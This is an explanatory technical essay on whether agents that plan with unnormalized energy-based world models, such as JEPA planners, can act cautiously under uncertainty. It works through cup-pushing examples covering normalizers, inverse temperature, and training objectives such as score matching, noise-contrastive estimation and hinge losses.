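# Can agents that plan with unnormalized energy models act cautiously under uncertainty?

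## Energy models and how agents plan with them

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that gives each combination of its variables a number, called the energy, which is lower when the combination fits together better. Researchers have built image classifiers, handwriting readers and image generators this way, and some of them, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, now want to build whole agents from energy-based models. Such an agent would have a world model, which is a learned model that predicts or scores what follows from a situation and an action, and it would act by searching for the plan with the lowest energy. It would not need to compute probabilities to do this. Textbook accounts of careful choice mostly begin with probabilities, which raises the question of how an agent without them could act cautiously.

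### From energies to probabilities

A robot arm might push a cup that stands near the edge of a table. The situation x is the cup's position, the action a is a five-centimetre push, and the outcome y is that the cup slides and stops, tips over, or falls off the table. An energy function E(x, a, y) assigns each outcome a number, which is lower the more compatible the outcome is with that push from that position. In this example, the energies are 1, 3 and 4, respectively.

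For an energy model, inference means finding the outcome with the lowest energy, here the cup that slides and stops. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) explain it with a photograph and six possible labels (animal, human figure, airplane, truck, car, none of the above). The model computes the energy of each label and returns the label with the lowest. Checking every candidate is easy with six labels, but when the candidates are all English sentences or all possible images, the model needs a search procedure, which may return an answer whose energy is low but not the lowest.

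The usual way to get probabilities out of energies is the Gibbs distribution:

P(y | x, a) = exp(−β E(x, a, y)) / Z(x, a)

Here Z(x, a) is the normalizer, or partition function. It is the sum of exp(−βE) over every possible outcome, or the integral if outcomes are continuous, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly energy differences affect relative probabilities. An outcome with one unit less energy than another is about 2.7 times as likely when β is 1 and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. For the cup, with β = 1, Z = 0.368 + 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.436.

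| Outcome | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides and stops | 1 | 0.368 | 84% | 98% |
| Tips over | 3 | 0.050 | 11% | 1.8% |
| Falls off | 4 | 0.018 | 4% | 0.2% |

A model that supplies the energy column and stops there is an unnormalized model.

People use the term "energy-based model" in two ways. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, mostly treat an energy as an unnormalized probability distribution. Their formula for an energy-based world model includes the normalizer Z, which has one value for each state and action. LeCun and his co-authors (2006) presented energies as an alternative to estimating probabilities. In their usage, an energy function need not represent any distribution, as long as the correct answer has the lowest energy.

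Computing Z for three outcomes takes three exponentials and a sum. For video, each possible frame is an outcome, and Z has a term for every one. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, the input size for the robot controller in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), holds 196,608 one-byte values, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits. That is too many terms to add up, and there is generally no formula for the total when a neural network computes the energy. For some energies over continuous outcomes, the integral does not even converge, as LeCun and colleagues point out.

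Dai and Du describe several ways to build a probabilistic model that avoid the difficulty of computing Z. An autoregressive model, the type behind chatbots, splits a long output into small steps and normalizes each step separately. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, learns the slope of the log-probability, and Z drops out of the slope because it is the same for every outcome.

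### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun prefers to avoid the problem by not predicting frames at all. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has two main parts. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a list of numbers called its representation. The predictor takes the current representation and an action, and predicts the representation of the next observation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a small JEPA, trained on a single graphics processor, that represents each frame with 192 numbers.

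Training compares the predicted representation with the representation that the encoder computes once the next frame arrives, and the gap between them, typically the squared distance, is the error to reduce. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, define the energy of a JEPA as exactly this prediction error. In the notation used for the cup:

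E(x, a, y) = ‖ predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y) ‖²

An outcome is compatible with a push if its representation lands close to the predicted one.

If the encoder gives the same output for every frame, the predictor is always right and the error is zero everywhere, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the engineering in the field goes into preventing it. One remedy is to freeze an encoder already trained on other data, as *V-JEPA 2* does when it adds actions. Maes and colleagues train everything together and add a penalty that makes the representations spread out like a multidimensional bell curve, checking the spread along 1,024 random directions. This bell curve describes how representations are spread over the training data and is not a forecast. Terver and colleagues use several penalties at once, including one that trains the model to recover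 the action from two consecutive representations. Their best model succeeded in 97% of trials on a simulated task of navigating between two rooms, but success fell to 1% when they removed that penalty.

### One planning cycle

Push-T is a common test for these planners. A simulated agent must push a T-shaped block to a target position, which the planner receives as a picture.

The encoder first turns the current frame and the goal picture into representations. The planner then draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sequence has five steps, and each step bundles five elementary actions, so a plan extends 25 elementary actions ahead. For each sequence, the predictor predicts the representation after the first step, then uses that prediction and the second step's actions to predict the next representation, and so on through the fifth step. The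 cost of the sequence is the latent distance, which is the distance between the last predicted representation and the representation of the goal.

The planner then keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest latent distance, computes their mean and variance, and draws 300 new sequences from a normal distribution with those values. On Push-T it repeats this up to 30 times, so it may score 9,000 sequences for one plan. The distribution narrows around a region of plans with small latent distances, and the planner returns the distribution's mean. This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The agent carries out all or part of the plan, observes the new frame, and plans again. Maes and colleagues run all five steps before replanning, whereas the *V-JEPA 2* robots carry out only the first action.

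Two parts of this cycle, the planner's probability distribution and the latent distance, are less informative about uncertainty than they look. The planner uses the distribution to search over action sequences. When it narrows, the search has settled, but the outcome may be as uncertain as before. *V-JEPA 2* calls the latent distance a "goal-conditioned energy function", but it differs from the energy function of the cup example. E(x, a, y) rates how well an outcome fits a situation and an action, whereas latent distance rates a plan by how closely its predicted ending resembles the goal picture. A low value means a close resemblance, which a planner can get from a prediction that is quite wrong.

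The method works on real hardware, within limits. *V-JEPA 2* tested its controller on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arms always reached a target position. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time when given two intermediate goal images, but a simple grasp of a box succeeded only 25% of the time. Planning took 16 seconds per action, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. The paper also tested Cosmos, a video-generation model, in the same kind of planning loop. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, and the arms never completed a pick-and-place.

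By November 2026, the weak point seemed to be the search for low-scoring plans. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports that the plain cross-entropy method fully solved 62 of 96 Push-T episodes with one latent world model and 68 with another. An improved version of the search solved 71 and 78. The study's diagnostic probe labelled most of the remaining failures (19 of 25 and 14 of 18) as search failures, leaving only a minority to attribute to the scores. These results come from a single benchmark with a simulated block. Still, as search improves, performance will depend more on whether the lowest-scoring plan is actually a good one.

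### The case for energies

LeCun has made versions of this argument for twenty years. "A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning" (2006) says that probabilistic modelling "comes with a high price" and that designers should avoid it when the application does not require it. The standard example was steering a robot, where the right action only needs to have the lowest energy. The tutorial also warns that energies are measured in arbitrary units.

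*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper dated 27 June 2022 (LeCun, 2022), proposed an architecture for a complete agent that learns, reasons and plans. Lecture notes by Dawid and LeCun (2023), *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe its modules: perception, a world model, a cost, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task. Part of the cost is hard-wired and part is learned. Dawid and LeCun suggest that in rich, high-dimensional settings designers "may need to give up" on representing probability distributions over predictions, but concede that uncertainty is harder to understand without such distributions.

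LeCun's advice has since become blunter. In a Paris talk in February 2025, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", in contrast to language models that get their safety from fine-tuning. His slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025), *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, list recommendations to researchers, including "Abandon probabilistic model in favor of energy-based models". The list also includes abandoning generative models and reinforcement learning.

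*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, is the best source for the reasons behind the slogan. LeCun begins with text, where a model can give every possible next word a probability because there are finitely many words. With video, most of what will appear in the next frame depends on details that are not in the input, and "we don't know how to produce a probability distribution over all possible video frames". He says that scientists in this position change the description. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature while ignoring the position and velocity of every molecule. A JEPA should likewise learn a representation that leaves out whatever it cannot predict. In his view, energy is the only way to interpret what such a model does. Training should produce low energy around the data and higher energy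 elsewhere, and planning then becomes a search for actions that lead to a desired state. LeCun thinks that pure language models lack this kind of search.

This case combines two claims, that a model should predict representations rather than pixels and that it should do without probabilities. The comparison with Cosmos supports the first, at least for planning on a limited computing budget. It doesn't test the second, because the Cosmos planner also chose its actions by latent distance. If anything, the first claim weakens the second. Intractability is a strong argument against pixel-level models, but a much weaker one against probabilistic prediction in the representation space LeCun recommends. Normalizing a distribution over all possible frames is intractable, whereas a Gaussian over a 192-number representation has a simple, known normalizer. *VJEPA* (2026) takes this probabilistic approach,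 using a joint-embedding predictor with an explicit predictive distribution. Simple distributions like a Gaussian may not describe real futures well, though, especially futures that branch.

### What caution would require

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes that remains even with a perfect model, such as whether a cup will tip when the push varies a little each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the cup is made of a material that never appeared in training.

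Cautious behaviour takes several forms. Risk aversion means giving bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. Abstention means declining to answer or act when uncertainty is too high. Deference means leaving a decision to a human or accepting their correction.

LeCun's 2025 slides address these concerns with a world model whose extra variables represent the different ways things might go, a planner that can prepare for the worst case or the average case, and guardrail costs, fixed terms meant to rule out harmful plans. But the slides also list "Planning in the presence of uncertainty" among the problems still to solve, along with preventing bad plans where the model is unsure. In the *Dædalus* conversation, LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. He gives curiosity as an example of how to use that ability. When the outcome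 of an action is uncertain, the system takes the action, sees what happens and corrects its model, much as an infant learns about gravity by dropping toys from a high chair. For an agent with a cup at the edge of a table, or in any situation where a mistake would do more damage, the same uncertainty might be a reason to stop and ask.

An agent may plan with energies and never turn them into probabilities. Whether it can still be risk-averse, abstain when it is unsure, and defer to a human depends on what it is missing. It may lack only the normalizer, Z, in which case computing Z would give sensible probabilities. Its training objective may never have tied energies to how often things happen, in which case normalizing them gives numbers that add up to one but mean little. Or it may produce probabilities that are not calibrated, meaning that they don't match observed frequencies, as when a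 cup given a 4% chance of falling falls 20% of the time. Knowing Z would fix only the first problem.

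## What an energy does not say until it is normalized

A sceptic about cautious energy-based agents could reason in four steps:

1. Caution requires probabilities, because a cautious agent has to weigh how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is.
2. Getting probabilities out of energies requires a normalizer.
3. Agents that plan with unnormalized models have no normalizer.
4. So these agents cannot be cautious.

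The claim that caution requires probabilities is open to dispute, since a rule like "avoid any plan that could break the cup" doesn't mention them. The two claims about the normalizer are ambiguous, although they look safer. An agent may have no normalizer because nobody has computed it, or because no such number exists. The sceptic's conclusion requires something close to the second case, but the first is much more common.

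### What the energies already fix

The normalizer Z(x, a) is the sum of exp(−βE) over the outcomes, so it contains no information beyond the energies and β. If β is fixed and the sum is finite (Dai and Du state the condition as 0 < Z < ∞), the energy function determines the probability of every outcome, even if no one computes it. For the cup at the edge of the table, energies of 1, 3 and 4 with β = 1 determine probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%.

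Some questions about likelihood don't need Z at all. Dividing one Gibbs probability by another for the same action makes Z cancel:

P(y₁ | x, a) / P(y₂ | x, a) = exp(−β [E(x, a, y₁) − E(x, a, y₂)])

With β = 1, the energies 3 and 4 are enough to show that the cup is 2.7 times as likely to tip over as to fall off. But that ratio is consistent with either a 20% or a 0.4% chance of falling, and an agent told to keep breakages below 1% has to tell those apart. Miranda (2026) writes in the draft blog post *Why Energy-Based Models?* that the normalizing constant Z cancels in energy differences, but that a negative energy "is not a probability".

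Adding the same amount c(x, a) to the energy of every outcome of an action also leaves the distribution unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the Gibbs formula by the same factor, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In the cup example, energies of 101, 103 and 104 give the same probabilities as 1, 3 and 4. An energy of 4 therefore means nothing on its own. LeCun and colleagues conclude in their 2006 tutorial that, for models trained by maximum likelihood, an answer's energy can be judged only against the energies of the other answers.

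The tutorial sorts models into five grades by how hard Z is to compute, from trivial (a handful of outcomes to add up), through those with a formula, an efficient algorithm or a decent approximation, to intractable ones where only sampling is left. Approximations have improved since then. Dai and Du describe methods that train a second network to predict log Z for each input, as well as a lower bound on log Z that can be computed using any tractable distribution. Z exists in these cases, but an error in estimating it can be serious. If the bound puts an action's log Z too low by 1, every outcome of that action looks 2.7 times as likely as it should, accidents included.

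### Energies with no distribution behind them

Some energy functions cannot be normalized at all. *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture slides by LeCun and Huang, shows two energy surfaces that both compute y = x², because each has its minimum there. One is quadratic in y, so it rises ever more steeply away from the right answer, and its Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian. The other is saturated, meaning it rises and then levels off. The saturated surface has "no probabilistic equivalent", because its flat part adds the same positive amount to the normalizing integral for every further unit of y, which makes the integral infinite.

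As a simplified example, suppose the energy is 0 in an interval of width 1 around the right answer and 5 everywhere else, with β = 1. If y can range over a length of 10, the interval around the right answer gets 94% of the probability. Over a length of 100 it gets 60%, and over a length of 1,000 only 13%. As the range grows without limit, the interval's share goes to zero, even though the lowest energy stays in the same place.

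This matters particularly for joint-embedding models. The 2006 tutorial describes an architecture that passes x and y through separate networks and takes the distance between the two outputs as the energy, which is the basic layout of a JEPA without the action. If the network for y has bounded outputs, the energy is bounded too, and the integral over an unlimited range of y diverges. The problem is milder for camera frames, because there are finitely many of them and Z is therefore always finite. But the trouble with the stretch of length 1,000 remains. The number of possible frames has 470,000 digits, so the absurd frames can together outweigh all the sensible ones even if each has only a tiny weight. Normalizing such a model would give valid probabilities, but they would be useless for planning.

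According to the tutorial, the usual fix is to add a term that depends only on y and grows fast enough for the integral to converge. This term acts as a prior, representing how plausible each outcome is before anyone looks at x. The resulting probabilities therefore depend partly on the designer's choice of prior.

Statisticians have run into the same problem. *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) distinguishes models whose normalizers are finite but intractable from "improper" models that have no finite normalizer. One of its examples is Tukey's loss, which grows with the size of an error up to a cut-off and then stays flat, so that a few outliers can't dominate the fit. Analysts can't choose the cut-off by minimizing total loss, because a smaller cut-off always gives a lower loss, down to a cut-off of zero, where every error has the same loss.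 The paper instead uses a score based on the slopes of the log-density, which exist even when the normalizer does not. Analysts can therefore compare even a model without a Gibbs distribution with data, but an agent still can't use the model to calculate the probability of an accident.

### Comparing one action with another

A planner has to choose between actions, and here leaving out Z can do real damage. The negative logarithm of the Gibbs formula for reaching the goal is

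−log P(goal | x, a) = β E(x, a, goal) + log Z(x, a)

Ranking actions by the energy of the goal gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of the goal only if the log Z term doesn't upset it. In general log Z varies with the action. Take two actions, with β = 1:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the goal | 1 | 2 |
| Other outcomes | nine, each with energy 1 | one, with energy 4 |
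| Z | 3.68 | 0.154 |
| Goal energy + log Z | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| P(goal) | 0.10 | 0.88 |

A planner that picks the action with the lowest goal energy chooses A and reaches the goal one time in ten, because ten different outcomes fit equally well under A and the goal is only one of them. Under B, the goal fits slightly worse, but hardly any other outcome fits well. The goal's energy doesn't reflect this difference, which lies entirely in the energies of the other outcomes. The choice is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to all ten of A's energies would leave A's probabilities unchanged but make the planner switch to B.

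Dai and Du point out that one energy function can represent either a joint or a conditional distribution, depending on what the normalizer covers. If the energies describe how often each action and outcome occurred together in the training data, a single normalizer covers both actions. On this reading, people took action A in 96% of the recorded cases, and A accounts for 73% of all the successes only because people tried it 24 times as often as B. The lowest goal energy then correctly identifies A as the action that most often accompanied success, but a planner needs the action most likely to bring success about.

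Researchers have met this fault in working systems. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to score how well a future state fits a current state s and an action a. (A high score corresponds to a low energy.) In one version of the method, the network has to pick the true future state s_f out of a batch that also contains random ones. All the candidates in that test share the same s and a, so adding any amount to all their scores leaves the training loss unchanged. The best possible score is therefore

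log [ p(s_f | s, a) / ( p(s_f) c(s, a) ) ]

where c(s, a) is an arbitrary positive function. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the action with the highest score need not be the one most likely to reach the goal. Their remedy is a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the square of an estimated log normalizer, which pushes c towards 1 for every state and action. Another version of their method avoids the problem by having the network label each pairing separately as real or random. Adding a constant would then spoil the labels, and the only unknown factor left is p(s_f), which is the same for every action.

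*Contrastive Value Learning* (2022) also reports a constant that depends on the action, and adds a penalty on the normalizer to its training objective. *ViSA* (2026), a paper on contrastive reinforcement learning, still includes the arbitrary function in its statement of the best possible score. These repairs take little work because a planner that only looks for the likeliest route to its goal doesn't need to know Z, as long as Z is the same for every action.

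On one natural reading, a plain JEPA already meets that condition. Its energy is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations, and planners use the same distance with the goal in place of the outcome. The integral of exp(−βE) over the whole representation space is (π/β)^(d/2), where d is the length of the representation (192 in LeWorldModel), so it is the same for every situation and action. The integral would also be constant for any energy that depends only on the difference between prediction and outcome, and the tutorial lists the quadratic case among the trivial ones. The smallest latent distance therefore corresponds to the highest probability density at the goal, and the mistake in the table cannot occur.

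The sceptic should take little comfort from losing this point, but neither should the designer from winning it. Z is constant here because the implied distribution is a Gaussian with the same spread for every action. A push in the middle of the table and a push at its edge come out equally uncertain. For such a planner, the claim that it has no normalizer is simply false, and the normalizer it has is of no help in telling a safe plan from a gamble. (If one sums over the frames a camera could actually record, instead of over the whole representation space, Z may vary with the action again, and nobody can compute that sum.)

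### The size of a unit

Adding the same constant to the energy of every outcome of an action leaves the outcomes' relative probabilities unchanged, but rescaling the energies changes them. Suppose a gamble either gains 1 or loses 100, and the loss has an energy 3 higher than the gain.

| | Probability of the loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.7% | −3.8 |
| β = 2 | 0.25% | +0.75 |

An agent that maximizes expected value declines the gamble at β = 1 and accepts it at β = 2, although the energies are the same in both rows and the gain is more likely than the loss in both. The decision changes at β ≈ 1.54, where the loss has a probability of 1 in 101.

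For a gamble that gains G or loses L, with an energy gap of Δ, the agent switches from declining to accepting at β = log(L/G)/Δ. If the possible loss were 10 instead of 100, this threshold would be about 0.77, and the agent would accept at both settings. A wrong scale therefore matters when a rare outcome is much worse than the usual one, which is when an agent should be careful, but it does no harm when the stakes are even and the likelier outcome is clear.

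The Gibbs formula does not set the scale of the energies. The tutorial calls β an arbitrary positive constant, and LeCun and Huang write the relation in reverse, E = C − (1/β) log P, with both C and β free to choose. A single distribution therefore gives any number of energy functions that agree on which outcome is best. C cancels when the energies are converted back to probabilities, but β has to come from either a training objective that ties energy differences to frequencies or later measurements of how often outcomes occur. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, so a model that only had to rank outcomes correctly could match either row of the table.

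A similar problem arises when a planner adds energies from different sources. Dai and Du note that separately trained energies have no common scale, so someone must choose the weights in the sum, which act as inverse temperatures. Suppose one plan has a goal energy of 2 and a guardrail energy of 1, while a riskier plan has a goal energy of 1 and a guardrail energy of 1.5. With equal weights, the planner picks the riskier plan because its total is 2.5 rather than 3. If the guardrail counts three times as much, the riskier plan's total rises to 5.5 and the planner picks the other plan, whose total is 5. Dai and Du advise reading such a sum as an objective rather than as a product of probabilities, unless each energy is a log-density up to a constant. Minimizing the sum meets all the requirements if they are compatible, but the outcome depends on the weights if they conflict.

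Averaging the forecasts of two models is harder still, because each forecast must first be divided by its own normalizing constant, Z. In Dai and Du's example, adding the unnormalized curves of a narrow and a broad distribution gives the broad one 72% of the weight instead of half.

Probabilistic systems can have these problems too. LeCun and Huang point out that builders of speech recognizers raise one probability to a power before multiplying it by another because the system works better that way, and then have to come up with a justification. This exponent is a hand-tuned inverse temperature. But a normalized model's probabilities are definite predictions of frequencies, which people can check.

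### What the 2006 tutorial asks of a model

LeCun and colleagues anticipated much of this in a tutorial that lists four kinds of question a model might be used to answer. LeCun's later lecture slides, *Energy-Based Learning*, add what training has to achieve for each. The last column of the table below follows from the definitions.

| Question | Example | What training must achieve | Changes that do no harm |
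|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is best? | Should the robot steer left, right or straight on? | The correct answer has the lowest energy | Any that leave the minimum where it is |
| Which of two answers is better? | Choosing samples in data mining | The energies put all answers in the right order | Any that preserve the order for each input |
| Is this answer compatible with the input? | Is this a face? | Energy rises as the image looks less like a face | Any that preserve the order across all inputs, if the threshold moves too |
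| How probable is each answer? | Supplying another system with forecasts | Energy differences are "just so" | Adding a constant for each input |

The tutorial treats decision making, including its example of steering a robot, as a question of which answer is best. In an earlier lecture, *Energy-Based Models*, LeCun makes it a rule that one should never train a machine to answer a harder question than necessary. A robot facing an obstacle must turn left or right, so a distribution over steering angles is of little use to it. Estimating one would also put effort into regions that the robot's search never reaches.

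This is hard to fault as an account of that robot, but the answer Y in the steering example is an action, and the training data include the correct action for each input. Whoever supplied those examples had already weighed the risks. For a planner with a world model, Y is an outcome, no one has marked the correct action, and the agent must weigh the risks itself.

Knowing which outcome has the lowest energy is then not enough. If the energy of the cup falling off drops from 4 to 1.5, the cup sliding and stopping still has the lowest energy, but the chance of a fall rises from 4% to 35%. A model could pass the steering test perfectly and still get that chance wrong. An agent could instead learn an energy over actions from people who acted cautiously. It would then copy their caution without using probabilities, at least in situations like the ones those people faced.

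According to the tutorial, the only consistent way to combine separately trained models is to turn the energies of all possible answers into a normalized distribution. The tutorial recommends estimating probabilities when a system's output goes to another, separately built system or to a human decision maker. An agent that refers a risky choice to its supervisor, along with an estimate of what might go wrong, closely fits this description. The tutorial also warns that the Gibbs formula does not by itself produce good probability estimates, because their quality depends on how the model learned its energies from data.

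## Training objectives that make energies behave like probabilities

Suppose a robot pushes cups near the edge of a table 10,000 times, and a cup falls in 2,000 of those trials. A model trained on this record should learn energies whose Gibbs distribution gives a fall a probability of 20%. Whether it does depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Some objectives are minimized only when the model's probabilities match the recorded frequencies. Others are minimized by energies that identify the most likely outcome but not how likely it is.

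### Grading forecasts

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected grade by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected grade. In their paper higher grades are better, but most newer work treats the grade as a loss, where lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes both this switch and a second meaning of "score" in statistics, the gradient of the log-density. "Score matching" is named after this gradient.

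Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If cups fall 20% of the time, a forecast of q for a fall scores 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q on average. This is highest at q = 0, so a forecaster trying to maximize the score would give a fall a probability of 0% instead of the true 20%.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% gets an average loss of 0.50, a forecast of 4% gets 0.68, and a forecast of 0% has an infinite expected loss. For an energy model, the score equals β E(x, a, y) + ln Z(x, a), and its average over the training data is the usual maximum-likelihood objective. Without the ln Z term, training could improve the score indefinitely by lowering all the energies together. *A Diffusive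 Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) explains that, with the term included, each training step lowers the energy of the recorded outcome and raises the energies of outcomes drawn from the model's own Gibbs distribution. In a flexible enough model, these two changes cancel when the model produces falls as often as they occur in the training data, which lets energy differences stand for odds. But drawing the samples usually takes computationally intensive simulation.

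A weaker kind of grade is enough for an agent that will only ever face one gamble. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, note that any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, in which the forecast determines the best action and the loss from that action is the grade. If the gamble either gains 1 or loses 100, the agent accepts whenever its forecast puts the probability of losing below 1 in 101. All such forecasts get the same grade, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. An agent that will face gambles with other stakes needs the probabilities themselves.

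### A grade that leaves out the normalizer

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, found a way to train a density known only up to a constant. The idea is to match slopes. If p is the density of the data and q the model's density, the objective is

½ ∫ p(y) |∇ ln p(y) − ∇ ln q(y)|² dy

where ∇ stands for the slope in every direction. This quantity is the Fisher divergence, and under standard smoothness conditions it is zero only if the two densities are the same. Nobody knows the slope of the data's density, but integration by parts removes it from the formula. What remains, apart from a constant, is the average over the data of a grade that Parry and colleagues write as

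S(y, q) = Δ ln q(y) + ½ |∇ ln q(y)|²

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of curvature. For a Gibbs distribution, ln q(y) = −βE(y) − ln Z. Since Z is the same for every outcome y, its derivatives with respect to y are zero, and the Hyvärinen score becomes

S = −β ΔE(y) + ½ β² |∇E(y)|²

The grade is low (good) only when the recorded outcome lies near the bottom of a sharply curved hollow in the energy. Sharpening the hollow helps only up to a point, because it also steepens the slope at outcomes away from the bottom, which raises their grades. Suppose the energy is ½(y − m)², multiplied by a scale factor β, and the recorded outcomes have mean m and variance 4. The average grade is −β + 2β², which is lowest at β = ¼. The Gibbs distribution then has variance 4, matching the recorded outcomes. An objective without a normalizer can therefore still set the energy's scale.

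Training objectives that leave out Z can have a closed-form solution when maximum likelihood doesn't. In an example from Parry and colleagues, readings come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but an instrument keeps each reading y only with probability k(y). The normalizer is then an integral that depends on the mean, and maximum likelihood typically has no explicit solution. The Hyvärinen score gives an explicit estimate of the mean, which is the average of y − d ln k(y)/dy over the kept readings.

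Parry and colleagues went on to characterize this kind of rule for densities on the real line. They call a rule local if it depends only on the density and finitely many of its derivatives at the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that uses the density's value alone. If the class of permitted forecasts is rich enough, every local proper rule is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus a part that stays the same when the density is multiplied by a constant, so only the logarithmic part depends on Z. Rules without that part exist for every even number of derivatives and for no odd number, and the Hyvärinen score, which uses two derivatives, belongs to the simplest group. A rule that leaves out Z is proper only if the function that generates it satisfies a concavity condition. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) has a matching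 result for discrete outcomes, where the rule uses the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes instead of derivatives.

An agent's energies can thus determine the right probabilities even if the agent has no normalizer during training or planning.

### Learning the normalizer as a parameter

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, took a different route, which turns density estimation into classification. One mixes real outcomes with artificial ones drawn from a known noise distribution, and trains the model to tell them apart by logistic regression. With ν noise samples for each real one, the model's probability that an outcome is real is

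exp(c − E(y)) / [exp(c − E(y)) + ν p_N(y)]

where p_N is the density of the noise and c is a trainable number (β is 1 here). Under maximum likelihood a free c would be useless, because raising it would improve the likelihood without limit. In the classification task a wrong c causes errors. If the real density at some point is 0.3, the noise density is 0.1 and ν is 1, then 75% of the samples found there are real. A model whose c doubles its density would put the figure at 86%. Training corrects this, and c settles at −ln Z.

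*NCE and its Generalizations* illustrates the process with a bell curve that has two trainable parameters, its precision and c. The area under the curve is generally wrong during training and becomes 1 only at the end. With enough data, NCE finds the true parameters, and as ν grows it becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood. In simulations, Gutmann and Hyvärinen found that NCE had a better trade-off between computing time and accuracy than score matching and two other methods.

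A world model needs more than one constant, because Z depends on the situation and the action. Ma and Collins studied this problem in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) for language models, where the context is the preceding words and the outcome is the next word. They proved that real-or-noise classification recovers the right probabilities if Z is the same in every context, or if the network is flexible enough to build ln Z into its scores. Otherwise it can fail. Giving every context its own constant would also work, but the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length. Mnih and Teh proposed separate constants for language models in 2012, but set them all to zero because that worked well in practice.

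The ranking version avoids the problem. The network sees one real outcome y₀ among K noise samples and has to pick it out, so training maximizes the average of

ln [ exp(s(x, a, y₀)) / Σₖ exp(s(x, a, yₖ)) ], with s(x, a, y) = −E(x, a, y) − ln p_N(y)

The sum runs over all K + 1 candidates. Ma and Collins proved that this objective recovers the right conditional probabilities even if Z varies with the context, and that one noise sample per real outcome is enough. However, a constant c(x, a) added to every score cancels in the formula, so training leaves it undetermined unless the form of the network rules out such shifts.

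InfoNCE, the ranking objective behind much contrastive learning, has this property and produces the arbitrary factor for which Eysenbach and colleagues added a small penalty. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on learning to reach goals safely, removes the constant after training. For each situation and action, the method averages exp(s) over random outcomes, where s is the score, and subtracts the logarithm of that average from s. Suppose the goal is twice as likely after action A as among random outcomes, and four times as likely after action B. The correct scores are ln 2 = 0.69 for A and ln 4 = 1.39 for B. If training adds an offset of 5 to A's score, it becomes 5.69 and the planner prefers A. The average of exp(s) is e⁵ for A and 1 for B, so the subtraction takes 5 off A's score and nothing off B's, and the planner chooses B.

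Even a corrected score of this type only gives probability relative to the noise density. A score of ln 4 for "the cup falls" means a 40% chance if falls make up 10% of the noise samples, but a 0.4% chance if they make up 0.1%. To enforce a limit on breakages, a planner needs the frequency of falls in the noise samples as well as the score.

### Objectives that lose the odds

Many energy-based systems use none of these objectives. LeCun and Huang, in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, describe a family of losses that only have to put the lowest energy in the right place. The hinge loss is one of them:

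max(0, m + E(correct answer) − E(best wrong answer))

The margin loss is zero once the correct answer's energy is at least m below that of every other answer. This is fine if each input has one correct answer, but a push from a given position may have several possible outcomes, and the recorded one differs from trial to trial.

Suppose the cup stays on the table with probability p and falls otherwise, and let g be the energy of falling minus the energy of staying. The hinge loss with margin m is max(0, m − g) when the cup stays and max(0, m + g) when it falls. For g between −m and m, the average loss is m + (1 − 2p)g, which decreases as g grows if p is more than half. The average loss rises once g exceeds m, because only the falls then contribute. It is therefore lowest at g = m for every p between 50% and 100%.

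| Chance that the cup stays | Best gap, logarithmic score (β = 1) | Best gap, exponential loss | Best gap, hinge loss (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 | 1 |

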